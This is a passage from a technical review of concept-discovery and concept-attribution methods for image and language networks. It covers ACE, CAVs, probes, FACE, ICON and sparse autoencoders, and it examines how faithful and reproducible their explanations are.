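A deletion test on 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes is more relevant to that question. Accuracy fell faster when the researchers removed HU-MCD's concepts in order of importance than when they removed ACE's or MCD's. When they instead added concepts to a hidden image, HU-MCD did as well as MCD or better, and ACE did about as well as adding concepts in random order. The three methods also differ in how they segment, cluster and score, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from masking.

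One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. Cleaner image segments don't prevent a method from finding misleading patterns, but they may make such patterns easier to spot.

### The images searched

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept the network and the explanation method the same and changed only the probe dataset, the images used to produce the explanation. The network was a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. The two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, both come from the Broden collection.

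Their simplest method predicts the network's answers from the concepts that people have labelled in each image. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
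| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |

Part of the difference may come from the labels, since an explanation can't include an ice rink if nobody labelled one. But the researchers also compared CAVs for 32 concepts that occur in both collections. The two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087), so they were about 85° apart. Each detected the concept well in its own collection.

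These results are compatible because several directions can detect the same thing. Suppose dogs raise two of a network's activations. Then the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect dogs, although they are at right angles. A classifier trained on a collection with many parks, where grass also raises the first activation, will rely on the second. One trained on living rooms, where sofas also raise the second activation, will rely on the first. Using the two resulting CAVs could then lead to opposite conclusions about whether "dog" raises a class score. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences between datasets explain their result. For example, 12% of Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k images.

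Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, as the images in ACE's original experiments did. They tested only labelled concepts, so their results don't show how much ACE's clusters would change with a different image collection. ACE would probably be at least as sensitive to that change as the methods they tested, because it finds only what is in the images it searches.

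### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's activations. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted for how common each one was. Average precision is high when a detector ranks images that contain the concept above images that don't.

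The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that one method used to explain it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The researchers argue that a concept can't be a correct explanation if it is harder to learn than the class it is meant to explain.

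This seems too strict. Five weak signs that fail on different images can together identify a bathroom more reliably than any one of them identifies a toilet. The comparison was also uneven, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. A network can also contain a concept that no flat boundary isolates, as in the tiger and zebra example. A low score is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

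Their third finding is that people miss more concepts and take longer when the list is longer. They asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts they could see in an image, then predict which of four classes the network had chosen. With 8 concepts to check, workers found 72% of those present and took about 17 seconds per image. With 32 concepts, they found 57% and took about 46 seconds. When workers could choose the length of an explanation and see how many predictions each length explained correctly, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64.

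The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit is mainly a preference. Predictions based on people's markings were right 65% of the time with 8 concepts and 64% with 32, so the longer list took more time but didn't make the predictions noticeably worse. People who saw only example images for each class did nearly as well (60%) and took about 12 seconds. ACE's 25 clusters per class are within the limit, while a sparse autoencoder's thousands of latents far exceed it, although only a few are active for any one input.

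### The examples on the other side

Every CAV separates a concept from something else, and analysts usually put little thought into the something else. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat a CAV as a random vector, because a different draw of examples would produce a different one. For the version that subtracts one average activation from the other, they show that

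$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\mu_C-\mu_N,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C}+\frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix and $n$ the number of examples. $C$ stands for the concept and $N$ for the non-concept examples.

Suppose a layer has one activation for stripes and one for outdoor scenes. The striped examples are mostly zebras on grassland, and their average activation is (3, 3). If the non-concept examples are indoor photographs with an average of (0, 0), the CAV points along (1, 1) and represents stripes and outdoor scenes equally. If they are outdoor photographs with an average of (0, 3), the CAV points along (1, 0) and represents only stripes.

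The choice can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. For an image with a gradient of (−0.2, 0.5), the sensitivity is about 0.21 with the first CAV and −0.2 with the second. More indoor photographs wouldn't help, because $n_N$ appears only in the covariance, so they would make the analyst more certain of the wrong direction.

Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of non-concept examples "rather arbitrary" and demonstrate an attack that manipulates a CAV to raise or lower TCAV scores. Because the attack is a worst case, it doesn't show how much ordinary choices change the scores, which the researchers leave to later work.

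ACE's concept examples are enlarged image pieces surrounded by grey, and it compares them with random images. If the random images are whole photographs, every CAV could partly encode the grey surround. Using random pieces prepared in the same way should prevent this.

### Learning a concept in one place and using it in another

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied what happens when concepts learned from one set of images are applied to another. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model converts an existing network's activations into scores for named concepts and trains a new classifier on those scores alone. The concept examples often come from a separate collection, such as Broden, because few tasks have their own concept labels.

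The researchers used artificial images with known concepts. Each task image showed one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and the model had to assign it to one of 36 classes. They taught the model the concepts either from images like these or from abstract patterns with the same labels.

| Concept examples | Concept accuracy on similar images | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
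|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same kind of image as the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The last column replaces the trained classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, so that "red", "striped" and "square" together mean a red striped square. With concepts from abstract patterns, the rule failed on most images, while the trained classifier still got every image right. The classifier had learned which scores go with each class, regardless of what the concept labels meant. On photographs, a model built on random directions did nearly as well as models with the same number of named concepts. With enough directions, random scores preserve most of the information in the activations.

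High accuracy therefore can't show that a "striped" score measures stripes. To estimate the risk without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from earlier work on transferring models between data sets:

$$\text{task error}\le\text{source error}+\tfrac12 d+\text{other terms},\qquad d\approx 2(1-2\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a simple classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of images by their activations. If the classifier can only guess, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is zero. If it is wrong 5% of the time, $d$ is 1.8, which adds 0.9 to the bound. Since the error it bounds can't exceed 1, the bound then rules out almost nothing. But $d$ is still useful for comparing collections. Across pairs of four artificial image sets, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy. This test would be worth repeating on photographs,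 where the meaning of a label may change as well as the appearance of the images.

Some models avoid the shift by using a vision-language model to label the task images automatically. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. Flipping a quarter of the correct labels at random still produced concepts that were 98% accurate, but labels from CLIP, a network that matches text to pictures, produced concepts that were only 56% accurate. Random errors cancel out in training, but if a labeller marks "boat" in every image that contains water, the resulting concept represents water. This is a reason for caution about discovery methods that get names or labels from such models, though the test images were simple shapes on white backgrounds, which these models rarely encounter.

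### Heart scans

Medical images combine several of these problems, because patients, scanners and surroundings vary and few people can check the concepts. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (Janik, Dodd and colleagues, 2021) applied ACE's approach to scans from 100 patients, of whom 20 were healthy and 80 had one of four heart conditions. The network, a U-Net, outlines the two ventricles and the heart muscle but does not diagnose disease.

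The heart makes up only about 10% of the pixels in a scan, so the researchers first cropped each image around it, using expert-drawn outlines. They then cut each crop into up to five segments, enlarged the segments, and grouped their activations into 65 clusters. Cropping made the heart easier to study, but it required labels and removed surroundings that the network might have relied on.

Several clusters corresponded to parts of the heart, including one that partly represented the right ventricle, but no cluster clearly represented a disease. For a typical concept, the highest and lowest TCAV scores among the patient groups differed by only about 0.03. The researchers think this is because training never gave the network information about the conditions. This network was therefore the wrong one to search for new signs of disease.

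ACE's size filters did little to find the important clusters. Of the 18 clusters that passed, 8 had a valid TCAV score, compared with 25 of the 47 that failed. The researchers still found filters useful for removing false concepts, such as a cluster of neighbouring slices from a single patient.

The networks also matched the experts' outlines much less closely on new patients, with an average overlap of 61–66%, compared with about 90% for patients in the training set. Some concepts may therefore be specific to the training patients. The evaluation drew on a radiologist's expertise, but Janik and colleagues conclude that the concepts need further clinical validation.

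### Diseased leaves

Plant images gave clearer results. In *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) ran ACE on an Inception-V3 network that sorts leaf photographs into 38 classes of healthy and diseased plants. The network correctly classified about 95% of test images from the same collection, PlantVillage. As in the original ACE, they segmented each photograph at three scales.

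High-scoring concepts for diseased leaves included spots, blotches and discoloured patches, while those for healthy leaves included vein patterns, which botanists use to identify plants. In the black rot class, diseased patches scored higher than unaffected parts of the same leaves. The researchers judged for themselves that these concepts matched what experts look for, and report no test with a panel of plant specialists.

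ACE also returned pieces of background with high scores. Photographs of apple scab had a light purple background, while those of spider mites on tomatoes had a darker, grey-brown one. Other concepts were shadows beside the leaves, which the network could confuse with dark spots of disease. In the classes the network recognised worst, most of the top concepts were background.

ACE found the backgrounds without anyone having to suspect them first. Amara and colleagues also suggest that reliance on the background contributed to the poor results in the weakest classes. This is plausible but untested. Small classes could also explain the errors (healthy potato had only 31 test images), and the TCAV score measures the effect of a small change in activation space. Placing the same leaves on different backgrounds would show whether the network's prediction changes.

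### Other medical images since 2025

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, consulted five gastroenterologists about explanations of a network that labels images from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. The explanations came from PCX, a method that groups a class's predictions by the internal features that contributed to them and shows a typical image, or prototype, for each group. The gastroenterologists recognised most prototypes as a particular finding, condition or part of the body and largely agreed on what they represented, but complained that the example images were too small.

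Some prototypes had nothing to do with the patient's health. For normal images, the network used the endoscope's tube and a green inset that shows the instrument's position. But when the researchers tested a hand-picked "instrument" concept with TCAV, it wasn't significant. Both results could be right, because TCAV gives one score for a whole class, while PCX can find a feature that matters only for one group of images within it. The researchers also ran the two methods on different test sets, which Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest could change the answer.

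Four of the five doctors liked the idea of explanations, but they disagreed about which kind, and several found the more detailed ones too complex to use during a procedure. Storås and colleagues conclude that the methods don't yet meet the requirements for clinical use and are more useful to developers.

Sparse autoencoders have also found both medical patterns and irrelevant ones. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained one on mammogram patch activations from a network that had learned from breast scans and radiologists' reports. The most active latents for masses and suspicious calcium deposits often matched the regions that experts had marked, but others reflected confounding factors. Training the network further on the diagnostic task made the concepts more separate. Together with the heart scan results, this suggests that what a network has learned to do affects which medical concepts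 a search can find.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained without labels contain features that match anatomy. A vision-language model names each feature from the images that activate it most and the information stored with them. This saves doctors a lot of work, but if the naming model made a consistent mistake, the label would be convincing and wrong. In cancer research, *CLEAR-HPV* applies k-means to small square tiles from microscope slides to find types of tissue associated with human papillomavirus. The tiles fill the whole frame, so the method doesn't need ACE's grey padding.

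Automatic discovery could matter a lot in medicine because collecting examples of concepts takes specialists' time. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, suggests that the need for such examples may be why researchers have made little use of concept-based explanations in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review from the same year, found six studies of how clinicians judged these explanations. The results were promising, but the largest study had only 46 participants. They found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. Doctors already have names for landmarks, so this finding is weak evidence about concepts that an algorithm finds without labels.

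*Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) identifies two limits of using unsupervised discovery to find flaws in medical data. Someone still has to inspect the results to find the direction that represents a flaw, such as a ruler beside a mole. A method that factorises activations may also return no such direction, so an analyst who finds no ruler among the concepts can't conclude that the network ignores rulers.

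## Does the model use the concepts that are discovered?

Finding a ruler among a network's concepts doesn't show that the network relies on rulers either. When researchers report that a network contains a concept, they may mean any of these claims:

- The concept is *readable*, so a classifier can tell from the activations whether it is present.
- The concept is *reconstructive*, so including it helps to rebuild the activations.
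- The concept is *used*, so the output would change if the concept changed and everything else stayed the same.

A CAV is evidence that a concept can be read from a model's activations, while NMF and sparse autoencoders optimize for concepts that reconstruct those activations. Neither property implies that the model uses a concept, and an analyst needs to know which concepts the model used to explain its decision.

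### Readable but not used

A probe is a classifier trained to read a concept from activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information the probe detects, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a partial safeguard called a control task, in which researchers give words random labels and test how well the probe learns them. This catches probes that memorise words, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on the concept.

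*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe's accuracy can overstate or understate how much an image network uses a patch of the image when counting objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from patches that showed objects, but those patches no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, such patches influenced the answer even though the probe read the count from them poorly. A plausible explanation is that by the final layers the network has moved the count to a separate token that collects information for the answer.

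Language models show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an older Google model. It used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe into latents, then compared the latents most aligned with the probe with those that most affected the model's behaviour. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the latents on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for latents aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe contained information that the model used, but which part couldn't be identified from the probe's direction alone. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also found little overlap between what drives a probe and what drives the generated text, in two smaller models.

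### A basketball score that ignores the ball

The earlier example of jerseys and balls shows how a concept can look important without being used. Let $z_1$ be the amount of jersey in a picture and $z_2$ the amount of ball, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the network's basketball score depends only on jerseys:

$$y=z_1 .$$

An analyst who tests only the ball will fit a line with a slope of

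$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_2,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_2)}=\frac{0.8}{1}=0.8,$$

which looks like a strong effect. If the analyst tests both concepts together, the best fit has a slope of 1 for jerseys and 0 for balls. Editing the ball out of a photograph while leaving the jerseys alone would leave the score unchanged. Statisticians call the error in the first test omitted-variable bias.

The network may not store the ball. If a layer stored only the amount of jersey, a probe could still use that to predict the ball and explain 64% of the ball's variance.

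One way to test whether a network uses a concept is to find the concept's direction with a probe, remove that direction from the activations, and measure the change in the network's performance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* credits this method to Elazar and colleagues. In the example, the method works if the layer stores jerseys and balls separately and the probe finds the pure "ball" direction. But if the layer stores only jerseys, the probe's direction for "ball" is the jersey direction. Removing it ruins the network's performance, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the network relies on the ball, when the test shows only that it relies on the direction labeled "ball".

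### Reconstructive but not used

Suppose a layer has one activation for background brightness, with a variance of 9, and one for stripes, with a variance of 1. If the two are uncorrelated and the analyst can keep only one, brightness gives the better reconstruction because it accounts for 90% of the variance. But if the zebra score depends only on stripes, this reconstruction is useless for explaining the prediction.

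Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, argue that ordinary NMF has this weakness, and that methods such as ICE and CRAFT inherit it. Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions:

$$\min_{U,V\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|A-UV\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the usual NMF reconstruction error. In the second, $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities that the network calculates from the original and reconstructed activations, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much $p$ and $q$ differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The network stays fixed while FACE adjusts the patterns and their amounts.

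A result called Pinsker's inequality turns the disagreement into a guarantee:

$$\sum_k|p_k-q_k|\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

FACE's average divergence for one network on ImageNet was 0.22, which means the probabilities can differ by up to 0.66 in total, and the probability of a single class could be wrong by up to 0.33. This loose guarantee applies to any method whose divergence is measured. CRAFT's average of 0.24 on the same network gives a total limit of 0.69. The bound from Kůr and colleagues shows that a small reconstruction error also gives a useful guarantee for networks that aren't too sensitive to small changes, although Bhusal and colleagues claim that it gives none.

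The researchers tested FACE on 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and 4,000 from four CelebA attributes. They used two networks and 25 concepts per class, and the table shows the results for one network, ResNet-34. The deletion score is the average loss of accuracy as concepts are removed in order of importance, so a higher score is meant to indicate a more faithful explanation.

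| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
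| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

On ImageNet, the method with the best reconstruction matched the network's predictions least well, while the method with the worst reconstruction matched them best. The difference between methods can be large for particular classes. In one test, the network correctly classified every original image. It also recognised all the COCO trains from FACE's reconstructions, but only 40% of them from CRAFT's.

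It is less clear that the penalty causes the improvement. When Bhusal and colleagues varied its weight on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every weight they tried from $10^{-25}$, which is practically no penalty, to $10^{-5}$, and it rose to 0.476 at a weight of 1. Yet they say that a weight of $10^{-5}$ significantly improves faithfulness. Starting values made a much bigger difference. For the class "golf", a standard method of choosing them gave a divergence of 0.09, compared with 1.49 for random ones. FACE's lead on ImageNet may therefore come more from how it searches for patterns than from what it optimizes. The penalty could still matter on CelebA, where they used a far larger weight.

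Matching the model's predictions also doesn't determine which patterns are right. The patches (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) from the section on NMF are exact mixtures of either (1, 0) and (0, 1) or (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the class score is the first number, the one for stripes, both pairs reproduce every patch and every prediction, so FACE's objective is zero for both. But the second pattern affects the score only in the second pair, where it is (1, 3) rather than (0, 1).

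### The rabbit's head or its fur

Bhusal and colleagues compared explanations of how ResNet-34 recognises rabbits. CRAFT ranked a concept they call "head" first, while FACE ranked "fur (body)" first. For grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other facial features. They argue that nobody should assume a network relies on the clues people find natural, which for rabbits may be the head.

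That principle is sound but doesn't show that FACE is right about the rabbit. FACE's better average scores are some evidence in its favour, though nobody knows the true answer for this class. The two methods also break the activations into different patterns, and a pattern's importance depends on which others are in the set. Changing the rabbits' fur while keeping their heads, and then the reverse, would be a more direct test. Bhusal and colleagues didn't do this. They also didn't run a user study to test whether people understand FACE's concepts, which they list as a limitation.

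### ICON: testing many concepts together

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) start from the problem in the basketball example. They argue that probes and CAVs mislead because they test each concept in isolation. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of labelled concepts and the outcome the network is meant to predict.

ICON first looks for a combination of activations and a combination of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. If $H$ is the table of activations and $C$ the table of concept labels, it finds lists of weights $u$ and $v$ that solve

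$$\max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1}\mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\,Cv).$$

It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search. Within each pair, it then ranks the concepts by weight and credits each one only with the variance that the concepts ranked above it leave unexplained. The shares of all the concepts and the outcome, plus an unexplained share $\sigma^2$, add up to one:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k)+\sigma^2=1 .$$

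In the basketball example, with only "jersey" and "ball" on the list, "jersey" has the larger weight, so it goes first and explains the whole score, leaving nothing for "ball". If nobody had labelled jerseys, however, "ball" would get 64% and the remaining 36% would be unexplained. The analyst could tell from the unexplained share that something is missing, but the ball would still look important.

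Giving shared variance to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it can understate how much the network uses weaker concepts. If the score were $z_1+0.9z_2$, the network would use jerseys and balls almost equally, but ICON would assign 91% of the credit to jerseys and 9% to balls. Rane and colleagues present this rule as a convention, because the data alone can't determine how to divide variance that two concepts share.

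### ICON's tests on known shortcuts

Rane and colleagues first used simulated images for which they knew the true importance of 100 concepts. Only 15 affected the images, so the other 85 had zero importance. They measured error on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement). In two hidden layers, ICON had errors of 0.34 and 0.22, while the best alternative had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 compared with 0.15).

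When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts increased from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a probe gave the irrelevant concepts rose at least eightfold, while the importance that ICON gave them rose by no more than 20%. The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the researchers defined true importance as a share of a layer's variance, which is what ICON estimates. They acknowledge that probe and CAV scores are on a different scale.

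The next test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers added a microscope-lens artefact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the dataset. As the artefact became more common, its share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

They then audited the network trained without the artefact, using images in which the lens and melanoma often occurred together. ICON gave the lens an importance of less than 1% in the last two layers, however strong the correlation in the audit images. The probe's score rose with that correlation and reached 12%. The lens was visible in the early layers of this network too, but not in the later ones. Tracing a concept through the layers can therefore help separate the concepts a network detects from those that affect its prediction. The researchers treated the correct importance as zero, although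 an unfamiliar artefact might still disturb a network's predictions.

One test of ICON used a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network was 60.0% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex. The probe also ranked sex highly, along with binge drinking itself and several health measures. A network retrained on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking was only 53.3% accurate. This supports ICON's attribution, but only indirectly, because the result comes from a different network.

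Another network estimated people's age from their scans. ICON attributed about 77% of its output to age and left about 22% unexplained. A probe ranked employment status and sex next after age, probably because both are related to age in the data. The researchers tested whether the output depended on each of eight other concepts after accounting for age and the other seven. They found dependence only on the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. ICON had ranked these three highest after age, though it gave each a tiny share.

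ICON tests only the concepts on its list, so it can't discover new ones. It also assumes that the network stores concepts linearly, so the unexplained share could come from concepts missing from the list or from concepts that the network stores nonlinearly. Even a concept with a large share needs a follow-up test of whether the network uses it, because ICON observes the network without changing anything.

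ICON could still check the results of a discovery method, but someone would have to label the concept in separate images. The discovered scores wouldn't be suitable labels, since they come from the activations and would explain them almost by construction. In the simulations, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, so labelling would be manageable for a few important concepts.

### What adding and removing concepts can miss

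The most common way to test whether a model uses the discovered concepts is to remove them and see whether its prediction changes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that such tests are unreliable because nobody has established what it means to delete a concept. Researchers usually set the concept's amount to zero, but zero may not mean "absent". If the concept were brightness, for example, no real photograph would have an amount of zero, so the altered activations might be unlike any that the network had ever produced. The network's accuracy could then fall sharply even if it never used brightness to distinguish between classes.

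*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several attempts to fix deletion tests. ROAR retrains the network on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the result then describes the retrained network instead of the original one the analyst wanted to explain. ROAD fills in the deleted area because the shape of a hole can reveal the class, as when a zebra-shaped hole still looks like a zebra. The paper's own method regenerates the input without the concept and compares the result with that of deleting the same number of randomly chosen items.

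In evaluating FACE, Bhusal and colleagues also report an insertion score, which is the average accuracy as they add concepts back to an empty set of activations. Both this test and the deletion test use reconstructed activations. If the network is only 40% accurate on a method's full reconstruction, removing concepts can't lower its accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, however well the method ranks them. A higher deletion score may therefore reflect a better reconstruction of the predictions, a better ranking, or both.

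Removing concepts one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. Suppose a picture contains both a jersey and a ball, and the network follows one of two simple rules.

| Rule for "basketball" | Remove only the jersey | Add only the jersey to an empty picture |
|---|---|---|
| Jersey *or* ball | Still recognised | Recognised |
| Jersey *and* ball | No longer recognised | Not recognised |

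Under the "or" rule, removing either concept alone changes nothing, so testing single removals would make both look unimportant. If the analyst removes them in sequence, the entire drop appears when the second is removed. Under the "and" rule, the same problem arises when adding concepts, because adding either one alone changes nothing. Testing both removal and addition helps, as do measures that vary concepts in combination, such as ConceptSHAP and the total Sobol index.

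### What completeness and interventions can miss

Completeness can be high for concepts that the network ignores. In the basketball example, the ball alone would explain 64% of the variation in the score. High completeness therefore shows that the concepts contain the relevant information, but not that the network uses those concepts.

Concept scores may also carry more information than their labels suggest, a problem called concept leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that leakage occurred even when researchers had deliberately removed the correlations between concepts. The survey covers networks built to predict through concepts, but the same concern applies to any score based on how well concepts predict. For example, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random directions did nearly as well as named concepts,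 so a high score can show little about the concepts themselves.

Interventions change the network's activations along a concept's direction and measure the effect on the output. They come closest to testing whether the model uses the concept, but if the direction is entangled with other concepts, the intervention will change those too. A strong push may also produce activations that never occur naturally. *Decodability is Not Causality* guards against this by checking that the model's output remains coherent after each change. Coherent text is a sensible minimum requirement, but it can't show that the activations were normal.

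An intervention that has no effect isn't conclusive either, because the network may have a second source of the same information, as under the "or" rule. The analyst may also have changed the wrong direction, since a concept's direction depends on the images used to find it. Changing the input doesn't require a direction, so the lens and the edited basketball picture are clearer tests. This method works best for objects that can be added or removed cleanly, and is much harder to use for concepts like "young" or "outdoors".

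### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

An explanation that matches the network closely may be hard for people to follow. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *UFO* for explanations based on labelled concepts. They explained the scores of a ResNet18 scene classifier using 16 or 32 concepts. To vary how understandable an explanation was, they described each concept as present or absent, as a probability, or as an unrestricted number. To vary faithfulness, they required the explanation to match either all the class scores or only the network's top prediction.

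The table compares the simplest descriptions with the most detailed ones. The numbers measure the distance between the explanation's class scores and the network's, so a lower number means a more faithful explanation.

| Classes explained | What the explanation had to match | Present or absent | Unrestricted numbers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Indoor and outdoor | All scores | 4.20 | 0.93 |
| 16 groups of scenes | All scores | 2.95 | 1.26 |
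| 20 specific scenes | All scores | 4.12 | 2.20 |
| Indoor and outdoor | Top answer | 7.13 | 15.08 |
| 16 groups of scenes | Top answer | 12.59 | 9.81 |
| 20 specific scenes | Top answer | 60.43 | 23.80 |

More detail made the explanation more faithful in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the explanation of indoor and outdoor scenes that had to match only the top answer. Probabilities didn't always fall between the two extremes either, so the trade-off is only a tendency.

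The choice of objective also changed which concepts appeared. For "bedroom", one explanation gave the most weight to "bed", "building" and "pillow", with "building" counting against the class. Another, which also used present-or-absent labels but had to match only the model's top answer, chose "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Across settings, the ten most important concepts for a class typically had only one or two in common. Part of this disagreement arose because the researchers chose a different pool of concepts for each kind of description. But the pools can't account for all of it, because the two bedroom explanations drew on the same one.

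Ramaswamy and colleagues assumed that a yes-or-no label is easier to follow than a number, but didn't ask people how well they understood these explanations. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether people recognise the concept at all. The trade-off may not be fixed, since HU-MCD beat ACE in both the matching task with people and the deletion test.

### A misleading concept or a bad habit

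An odd concept may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the network has learned something undesirable. When a probe detected a microscope lens in the network that had never trained on one, the explanation was misleading, and an analyst who acted on it would have tried to repair a fault that didn't exist. When ICON found the lens in the networks trained to depend on it, the explanation correctly showed an undesirable dependence, and the right response is to fix the network or its training data.

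ACE ranked basketball jerseys above the ball, but the network may or may not use them to recognise basketball. Most people would call jerseys the wrong reason to recognise the sport, but that judgement doesn't show whether the network uses them. Sensible concepts need the same scrutiny. If an explanation of a brain-scan network listed only plausible signs of disease, few people would check whether the network was instead relying on the patient's sex.

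Bhusal and colleagues warn that if a network is biased, a faithful explanation from FACE will reflect the bias. They recommend FACE for transparency and debugging, but not as a substitute for checking whether a network is fair.

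## Are discovered concepts reproducible, and do people read them correctly?

An odd concept may also be an accident of a single run. Most discovery methods start from random numbers, such as the initial cluster centres in k-means or the initial weights of a sparse autoencoder. A setting called the seed determines those numbers. If a concept disappears when the analyst changes the seed, it is hard to know how much it reflects the network.

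### Same data, different dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Both had 32,768 latents and learned from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small, older language model, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one autoencoder may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it switches on, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The researchers paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of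 at least 0.7 each time (an angle of at most about 46°).

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, the figure was 30% with 131,000 latents. The similarity cut-off of 0.7 seems fair, because the similarities fell into a high group and a low group. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for autoencoders that allowed more latents to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection, so an earlier finding that latents in neighbouring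 layers of Gemma match may depend on that choice.

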